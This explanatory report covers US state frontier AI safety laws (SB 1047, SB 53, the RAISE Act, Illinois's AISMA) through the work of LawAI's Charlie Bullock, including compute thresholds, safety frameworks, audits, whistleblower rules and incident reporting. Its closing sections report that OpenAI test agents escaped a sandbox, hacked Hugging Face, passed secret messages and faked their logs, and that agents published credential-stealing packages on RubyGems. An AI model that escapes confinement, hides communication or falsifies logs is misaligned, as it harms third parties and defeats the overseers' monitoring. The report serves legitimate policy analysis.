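# Charlie Bullock on the state frontier AI safety bills SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

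## Charlie Bullock, the three bills and whom they cover

Charlie Bullock is a lawyer and Senior Policy Director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation that studies how law can govern advanced artificial intelligence. He has a J.D. from Yale Law School, where he was an editor of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, and now advises state and federal policy makers on AI. His LawAI staff page, *Charlie Bullock*, lists recent research on federal preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law), whistleblower protection, and the consequences for AI of US courts no longer deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

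Much of this work relates to laws about "frontier models", the most advanced general-purpose AI models. California's legislature passed a bill on them, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 California enacted a successor, SB 53, and New York enacted the RAISE Act. The three bills place different requirements on companies, but each needs a rule for which models and companies it covers. The usual rule is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and critics have attacked it from the start.

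Bullock appears to have published no separate article on SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. The closest he comes to stating a view on coverage is in LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026), a proposal for changing SB 53 that his staff page lists among his publications. LawAI had earlier published two general studies, one on how to define "frontier model" and one on legal rules that drift from their purpose. Neither argues for or against any of the three bills.

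### The bills

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required the developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols and to keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have required outside audits from 2028, according to the California Assembly's 2024 analysis. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false comfort, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operates in a high-risk setting.

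Wiener later introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It requires less than SB 1047 would have. Large companies must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no particular standard for doing so, as the California Assembly noted in its September 2025 analysis.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more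 than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the initial training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A large frontier developer is one whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The legislature raised this threshold from $100 million. According to the National Law Review's summary, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents to the state, but only large ones must publish a full safety framework.

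New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores, passed the legislature on June 12, 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2025), both measures targeted large frontier developers, but the New York text used a training-cost test of $100 million, while California used revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with chapter amendments, which are changes a New York governor and the legislature agree on as a condition of signing. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, though some differences remained, according to Gluck's updated comparison (2026). They became law in March 2026.

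| Bill | Status | In force | Compute threshold | Cost or revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (final text) | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | More than 10^26 FLOP; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million; above $10 million for fine-tuning |
| SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP, later training included | Revenue above $500 million for large frontier developers; none for the rest |
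| RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | As passed, training cost of $100 million; as amended, revenue above $500 million |

Illinois followed in 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA), which imposes similar duties and adds third-party audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put California's SB 53 into practice, says the law inspired both the New York and Illinois frameworks. It also says the choice of which companies to cover is among the decisions that will shape California's risk management for years.

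### Defining a "frontier model"

A duty on frontier models cannot be enforced until someone can tell which models are frontier models. If the definition is vague, cautious companies comply when they don't need to, and others break the law without knowing it. LawAI's study *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reviews the elements a drafter can use in the definition and the drawbacks of each.

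Technical inputs are the easiest to work with. A developer can count the operations in a training run and estimate them beforehand, so it knows early whether the law will apply. The number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the size of the training dataset can also be measured and estimated in advance, but training compute tracks performance more closely and is harder to manipulate. However, compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, so a compute threshold can stop tracking the harm that worries the legislature.

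A definition can measure capability directly instead of using computing power as a proxy for it. Such a definition still works when engineers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. But benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, measure a general-purpose model's abilities badly, and nobody can run them until the model exists. A capability test can therefore govern a model's release but has trouble governing its training. Measuring risk itself would fit the law's purpose best, but it is even harder than measuring capability.

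LawAI also considers an "epistemic element", based on how well people understand a model. US chemicals law uses a similar test. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already in manufacture and treats anything not on it as new and subject to extra control, whether or not it is dangerous. Similarly, a model would leave the frontier category once regulators had become familiar with it. Someone would still have to decide when a model is familiar enough, which would again require a proxy, or else a regulator with the power to classify models. LawAI considers deployment context, such as the number of users or whether only a government agency has access, a useful supplement but too weak an indicator of risk to use alone. Using it as a supplement would partly address the second half of Newsom's veto message.

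The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP *or* if it used enough computing that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. After companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly removed the performance test. The final text covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million. The change made no practical difference in 2024, because a run of that size cost more than $100 million anyway, but it would have made a large difference over time. The cost test would have exempted more and more big models as computing got cheaper, whereas the performance test would have covered more and more small ones.

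Either a legislature or an agency can set the numbers in a definition. A definition in a statute carries the legislature's authority and is harder to challenge in court, but changing it takes another statute. An agency can move faster and knows the technology better. LawAI describes a common compromise in which the legislature defines the broad category and tells an agency to fill in the figures. SB 1047 would have done this in part by letting California's Government Operations Agency reset the compute thresholds, but not the dollar amounts, from 2027.

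The July 2025 version of SB 53 analysed by the California Assembly similarly let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by rule. The final law removed that power. The Department of Technology must instead recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" in an annual report, the first due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Only the legislature can act on those recommendations. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this unfavourably with the European Union, whose AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve.

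The choice carries an extra risk in a federal law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. LawAI gives the example of small electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better, so it could reject an agency's attempt to stretch "frontier model" to cover a new kind of system unless Congress had clearly given the agency the power to define the term. This matters for proposals such as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026. *Loper Bright* does not bind California's courts,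 which have their own rules on how much weight to give an agency's reading.

### When the number drifts

LawAI's other study, *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, takes the idea in its title from machine learning, where an AI system trained on an easily measured proxy for its designers' goal may learn to pursue the proxy instead. A legal rule is misspecified when its proxy term or metric no longer serves the rule's purpose. The rule can be underinclusive, missing cases it should cover, or overinclusive, covering cases it should not.

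The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US control on supercomputer exports in the 1990s. The government defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. The threshold was 195 in 1991. As ordinary commercial machines exceeded it, the Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and, after further increases, 85,000 in 2000. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked. The metric stayed in force until 2006, although according to LawAI it had borne no significant relation to the purpose of the controls for nearly seven years.

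A fixed training compute threshold can cover companies it shouldn't while missing others it should cover. As compute gets cheaper, more companies cross the threshold, including some whose models are by then unremarkable, and better algorithms let other companies build powerful models below it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends writing the rule's purpose into the text, reviewing the rule often, and giving an agency power to update it quickly. SB 53 provides for review but doesn't give an agency that power. The article warns that agencies often treat mandatory reviews as a formality, so the value of SB 53's review depends largely on whether the Department of Technology's first report contains a real proposal and whether legislators act on it.

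### Two models and a reporting duty

Suppose an older model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a newer one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP outperforms it. SB 53's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, so only the older, weaker model counts as a frontier model under the bill.

Developers could produce such a pair without a breakthrough. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a historical pattern in which algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. The older model uses 2.5 times as much computing as the newer one, a gap of about 1.3 doublings. At that pace, developers would match the older model's performance with the smaller amount of computing in about 21 months.

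If one company trained both models, the older one makes it a frontier developer, and it must report critical safety incidents involving that model. But if the newer model breaks out of a test environment and attacks another firm's servers, SB 53 does not require the company to report it, however much damage results. LawAI's October 2026 recommendation would close this gap by requiring frontier developers to report qualifying incidents involving any of their foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), whether released, internal or still in training. The proposal's other amendments, including a wider list of reportable incidents, would determine which events qualify.

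The answer changes if the newer model belongs to a different company that has never trained anything larger. That company is not a frontier developer under SB 53 and has nothing to report. The recommendation would not change this, because it keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the definition of "frontier developer". The company would become one only if it put more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP of further training into the model. The discarded Senate version of SB 1047 would have handled this case better. If the older model dated from 2024, the newer one would probably have met that version's performance test on its own.

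Some companies are in that position. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, fell below SB 53's thresholds. Outside analysts estimated at the time that only a few models, from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26 FLOP. That was more than in 2024, when LawAI wrote that the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, and the number has very likely grown since. An exact list is hard to compile because developers often don't disclose their training compute. The same problem arose in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public data does not show whether the internal model chiefly responsible was above SB 53's threshold. LawAI gives this as one reason for its proposal. Its main reason is that it expects models below 10^26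 FLOP will very likely surpass today's frontier in the near future.

### The dispute over size

Newsom's objection that size is a poor guide to danger has grown stronger since the veto. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that companies have turned from ever larger training runs to "reasoning" at the time of use, in which a model spends more computing on each answer, and that this undermines rules based on training scale. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning towards the total, but it does not count the computing that a finished model spends on its answers. Any fixed threshold also places heavy duties on one side and none on the other, a criticism that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* discusses. In SB 53's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the legislature acknowledged that models from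 smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

A compute threshold can be worth keeping even if compute is not an accurate measure of risk. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* illustrates this with speed limits. Driving above 55 miles per hour is sometimes safe, and driving more slowly can be dangerous, yet "Speed Limit 55" is far easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely". Under a compute threshold, a university laboratory or start-up likewise knows before it spends any money on training that the law does not cover it. Under a capability test, it could not know this beforehand, and a small company would have to pay for testing to learn that it was exempt.

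A more radical option is to regulate companies instead of models. A paper published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) in July 2025 recommends this, citing finance and insurance, where US law supervises the firm because its risky products change too fast to supervise one by one. LawAI's recommendation applies the idea only to incident reporting. This is consistent with comments that two of Bullock's LawAI colleagues, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), made in their own names on California's draft frontier policy report. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, they commended the report for recognising that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion.

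Broad coverage makes sense for reporting requirements, since a company that has no incident has little to report. The proposal still relies heavily on the assumption that any company capable of building a dangerous model will also have trained at least one above 10^26 FLOP. This assumption is probably safe for the largest American laboratories but may not hold for an efficient newcomer, and the 2024 objection remains unanswered in that case.

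Newsom has moved towards wider coverage. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules, some of them drawn from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Under the resulting recommendations, the state would set baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). A new legislature takes office on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with it on standards and "full incident reporting".

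## Published safety frameworks, audits and whistleblower protection

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to write down how it handles catastrophic risk, publish that account and keep to it, but they do not limit how much risk it may take. How much the public learns depends on who checks the account and on whether employees who know of a danger can safely report it.

### What companies must publish

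Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches one, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models the developer uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

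The transparency report on each new model is a separate document. A smaller frontier developer need only give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may put all this in the model card it would have published anyway. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

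Only California's Attorney General can sue over violations of SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. It covers missing or deficient documents, materially false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. The fine applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law without risking it. According to Gluck, SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

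New York copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, again only against large developers and only through the state's attorney general. The central duty is worded differently. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Gluck thinks the change of verb may have no practical effect. The 'in detail' requirement is more likely to matter, because it gives the attorney general an argument that a vague framework does not comply.

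### Compliance without content

In *Congress Should Do Something*, an article mainly about GAAIA, Bullock (2026) calls SB 53's light touch "a good thing", but he says the downside is that a company can meet every statutory requirement without revealing anything meaningful about how it reduces risk. His example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk often warns in public about superintelligence, but Bullock finds the company's framework "barebones" and says it describes xAI's practices in cursory and general terms. He thinks SB 53 gives California no realistic way to make xAI match the detail its competitors typically provide.

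In the framework it published on December 31, 2025, xAI (2025) states that it complies with SB 53. The framework covers two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and sets out quantitative thresholds and metrics. Anthropic says its own Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control, and uses a tiered system to evaluate a model's capabilities in these categories. The tiers make Anthropic's framework easier to check, because a reader can ask which tier a model has reached on, say, biological weapons. But xAI has thresholds too, so Bullock's complaint must be that they commit the company to too little, and he does not go through the two texts to show this.

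An exact threshold can still be uninformative. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, the company would accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The blogger ailabwatch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning a model that pursues the wrong aims with disastrous results. On June 30, 2026, xAI replaced its later December framework with one that sorts model behaviour into potential for abuse, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities (xAI 2026). Bullock wrote in mid-June, so his criticism applies to the December version.

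Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had made a harsher version of the same complaint in November 2025. It argued that SB 53 lets a large company announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment it regrets by publishing an updated policy. SB 53 does not even require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. The group preferred the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature had passed, which barred the release of models posing unreasonable risks. Governor Hochul's amendments then removed that ban.

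The group opposed SB 53 as a national standard but called it a good first step. Its position is close to that of Bullock, who wants federal rules on the minimum quality of frameworks, as GAAIA would allow. Until Congress acts, California has to rely on whatever companies choose to write. Because the state can seek a penalty when a company breaks its own framework, companies have a reason to write vaguely and avoid the liability that specific promises create.

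The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published the opposite criticism, that such laws cost more than their supporters admit. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate the hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These are rough guesses about an earlier version of the bill, which required third-party audits and banned "unreasonably" risky releases. New York dropped both requirements from the final act. Even the highest estimate amounts to less than one and a half full-time employees, a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Rinehart's better point was that the earlier bill's requirements overlapped, since a model that had passed a thorough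 audit would still have faced a separate test of reasonableness.

### New York's rulemaking power

The RAISE Act gives New York something California lacks, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) that can make rules to implement the act. The office may also consider requiring companies to report or publish more than the statute lists. DFS can itself impose penalties only over the ownership and contact details that large developers must file with it and the fees they owe. The attorney general handles deficient frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, which overstates its enforcement authority.

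Bullock accepts that the rulemaking power could in theory strengthen the transparency requirements. But he doubts that a New York financial regulator can supervise California software companies as rigorously and precisely as the US Department of Commerce could. He cites "practical and constitutional limitations" without saying what they are. The most likely constitutional limitation is the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits how far a state may burden business in other states. The act reduces that risk by covering only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

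The main obstacle for DFS may be a lack of expertise. Money should be less of a problem, because large developers pay the cost of running the scheme. Even without much expertise, DFS could issue a rule defining what "in detail" means for each of the ten topics. That would address the weakness Bullock identifies in xAI's framework, and would not require the office to judge whether a model is safe.

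### Illinois's audits

Illinois's AISMA requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first audits are due after January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Bullock considers the audit provisions well designed but expects them to fail. AISMA gives Illinois no explicit power to make rules, so its text alone determines what counts as a proper audit. It requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and an auditor with "demonstrated competence", terms that leave much open to interpretation. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Demanding auditors take up more of a company's time and effort, so companies have a reason to hire lenient ones, and auditors end up competing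 to be the least demanding.

A regulator could interrupt this by setting minimum requirements for an audit or by disqualifying lax auditors, but Illinois cannot do either by rule. Only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after something has gone wrong is left to deter a company from choosing a rubber-stamp auditor. Bullock adds that the state lacks the capacity to run a complex technical programme for companies based elsewhere, so a rulemaking clause alone would not be enough. GAAIA would give the job to a federal agency with power to license auditors.

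The statute has more safeguards than Bullock's summary suggests. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, forbids the company and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor must describe its methods and conflicts of interest, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, which allows outsiders to notice an auditor that never finds problems. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular result, but it can still look for a lenient auditor, as Bullock predicts companies will.

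The audit checks whether the company complies with the statute, including whether it follows its own framework. If the framework commits the company to little, even a strict auditor will find that it has kept its commitments.

### Violations of law and lawful dangers

Employees can know things that no framework or audit reveals. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign broad non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of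 the risks that worried them were not illegal.

Bullock's work on whistleblowers repeatedly addresses a gap in existing protections. California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or within their company, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the gap matters most with new technology, because the law lags so far behind it. When the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, its legality was uncertain, and the courts did not settle whether its successors were legal until 2005.

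After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom appointed a working group on frontier AI. Its draft report appeared to suggest protecting reports of lawful but risky conduct only where the conduct broke company policy. In *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned California in April 2025 that this rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because a company without a policy could not violate one. They recommended the standard that already protects federal employees, a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They also asked for a government hotline or office to receive reports securely, so that the information would reach someone able to act on it.

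While SB 53 was still a bill, the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which Bullock and Arnold describe as their own piece, argued that the bill's definition of risk was too narrow. The definition would have excluded a model that gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The piece also noted that the bill prohibited any "rule, regulation, or policy" against whistleblowing but did not mention contracts, so the ban might not have covered individual nondisclosure agreements. It praised the bill for covering contractors and unpaid advisers.

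The final law fixed the contract problem but narrowed its coverage. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk still omits conventional explosives from the weapons it covers.

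The report must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Covered employees may use an existing state hotline, which meets part of the April request. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the disclosure accuses. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

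The RAISE Act has no comparable protection for whistleblowers. None of the ten sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) concerns employees, and Gluck confirms the omission. The version Rinehart criticised in June 2025 did address whistleblowers. AISMA's engrossed text largely copies California's rule, including its narrow definition of a covered employee.

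### The federal proposals

Bullock calls the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, the gold standard. It protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, either to the government or within the company. They don't need to identify a violation, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and no contract can waive its protections. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that it would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, or disclosures to journalists and watchdog groups. They accept those limits partly because a broader law could let a disgruntled employee hand trade secrets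 to a competitor.

Sayidali and colleagues also consider it the strongest proposal, but they find gaps. It makes nondisclosure agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers but doesn't forbid companies to impose them, so an employee who doesn't know the agreement is unenforceable may stay silent. SB 53 is stricter because it bars frontier developers from entering into such contracts with covered employees at all. Sayidali and colleagues also want explicit protection for unpaid outside testers and a ban on taking back equity in retaliation. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered protections nearly identical to the proposal's as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

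GAAIA's whistleblower section is much weaker, and Bullock calls this "a serious defect". It protects only employees who report a violation of federal law. State laws, including California's, already protect those reports, so he thinks the section adds little. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote GAAIA with Representative Lori Trahan, had backed the broader standard a year earlier by introducing the House version of Grassley's bill. Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix the section.

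### An engineer's report

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on a training run at a large frontier developer. Tests show that the unfinished model could help hackers carry out attacks, which she believes would cause about $50 million in damage. The company has broken no law and has followed its framework, but it continues without better safeguards. She tells California's Attorney General, and the company fires her.

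| Text | Status | Does it protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | In force | No, because she reports no violation |
| SB 53 | In force | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No whistleblower provisions |
| AISMA | In force from January 2027 | No, for the same reasons as SB 53 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
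| GAAIA | Discussion draft | No, because she reports no violation |

SB 53 would not protect her. She trains models and has no responsibility for incident risk, so she is probably not a covered employee. Her damage estimate is a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk also counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so helping human hackers does not appear to qualify. The law would protect a colleague on the safety team who reasonably feared that the model would escape the company's control and kill more than 50 people. This protection would apply even if the model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, because the whistleblower chapter covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models.

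She might be better protected in a state whose general whistleblower law covers dangers that break no law. Illinois's law protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so it could cover her where AISMA does not. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as another state whose general law covers more than reports of violations. But most of the relevant employees work in California.

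Her position there would change if the company had promised in its framework to pause training when a model reached this level of hacking ability. Continuing to train the model would then violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect her report whatever her job. An engineer at a company with a vague framework has fewer such promises to cite. California retains some of the perverse incentive that Bullock and Arnold warned the working group about, because employees can safely report less when their company promises less.

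## Reporting safety incidents to the state

Employees may stay silent about a danger even when the law protects them. Incident reporting instead requires the company to tell the state when certain things go wrong. In SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature calls timely reports essential for the authorities to learn of emerging risks. What the state learns depends mostly on which events count as incidents, and in the law's first year the definition appears not to have covered the most prominent AI incident.

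### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
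- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A frontier developer must report such an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline instead of 15 days. This gives the state earlier warning, but a company often knows little about an incident's cause after three days. A short deadline therefore works best when developers must also follow up, but in California amending a report is optional.

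The report can be very brief. The developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

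Few people see a report after that. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, but they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised annual summary. It covers only critical safety incidents, so the first one may well leave out the breach of Hugging Face.

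### The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet, and disabled certain safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to solve the tests when they got past the controls isolating them and broke into the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model did much of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part.

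The agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to an investigation by the research non-profit METR cited in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026, Mission Local). On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

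Snow's conclusion is easy to accept for three of the four categories, because there is no sign that anyone was killed or injured, or that the damage came near $1 billion. The deception category is harder to rule out, because agents that fake their logs are deceiving their developer and subverting its monitoring. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not whether agents would falsify records.

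It is still unclear whether the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". It arguably did, because agents that coordinate in secret and break out of confinement have come closer to the loss of control that SB 53 lists among its catastrophic risks. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to do well on a test, and that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged their behaviour as unsafe. A company that prefers not to report can defend that choice. OpenAI could also argue that the internal model was not a frontier model, if its training used too little computing power to qualify.

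OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and reported it to the European Union's AI regulators. European law did not clearly require this, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In general, companies now decide how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

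### Newsom's order and LawAI's recommendations

Newsom responded on September 18 with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to consult Cal OES and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Among other things, the agency had to consider widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

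LawAI published its recommended amendments in October. Bullock's staff page at LawAI names no co-authors, but the proposal uses "we" throughout, so it is safest to treat it as LawAI's position and not his alone.

LawAI finds three defects in the current rules. First, the reporting thresholds are too high or too uncertain, so a foreign state could steal a model's weights without triggering a report unless someone was physically harmed. Second, reports contain too little information, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. Third, sharing is too limited, because Cal OES cannot pass a report to other developers exposed to the same failure and can only arguably pass one to other states.

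### Events that count without harm

LawAI's first priority is changing the definition of a safety incident. Its amendments would make four kinds of event reportable whether or not they cause harm: unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their alteration or theft; a model getting around its developer's controls; a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own; and damage to critical infrastructure or interruption of its service. Developers would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed, either within one of the catastrophic-risk categories or through automated AI research. The minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would no longer apply.

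The table applies both definitions to the July breach, assuming that the models involved are covered.

| Kind of event | SB 53 today | LawAI's amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | No, without death or injury | Only if the agents reached unreleased weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the harm was far too small | Only if the agents caused substantial property damage |
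| Loss of control, or circumvention of controls | No, without death or injury | Yes, the agents escaped the sandbox |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable | Yes, if it circumvented the developer's controls |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Not a separate category | Yes, the agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure | Not a separate category | Probably not |

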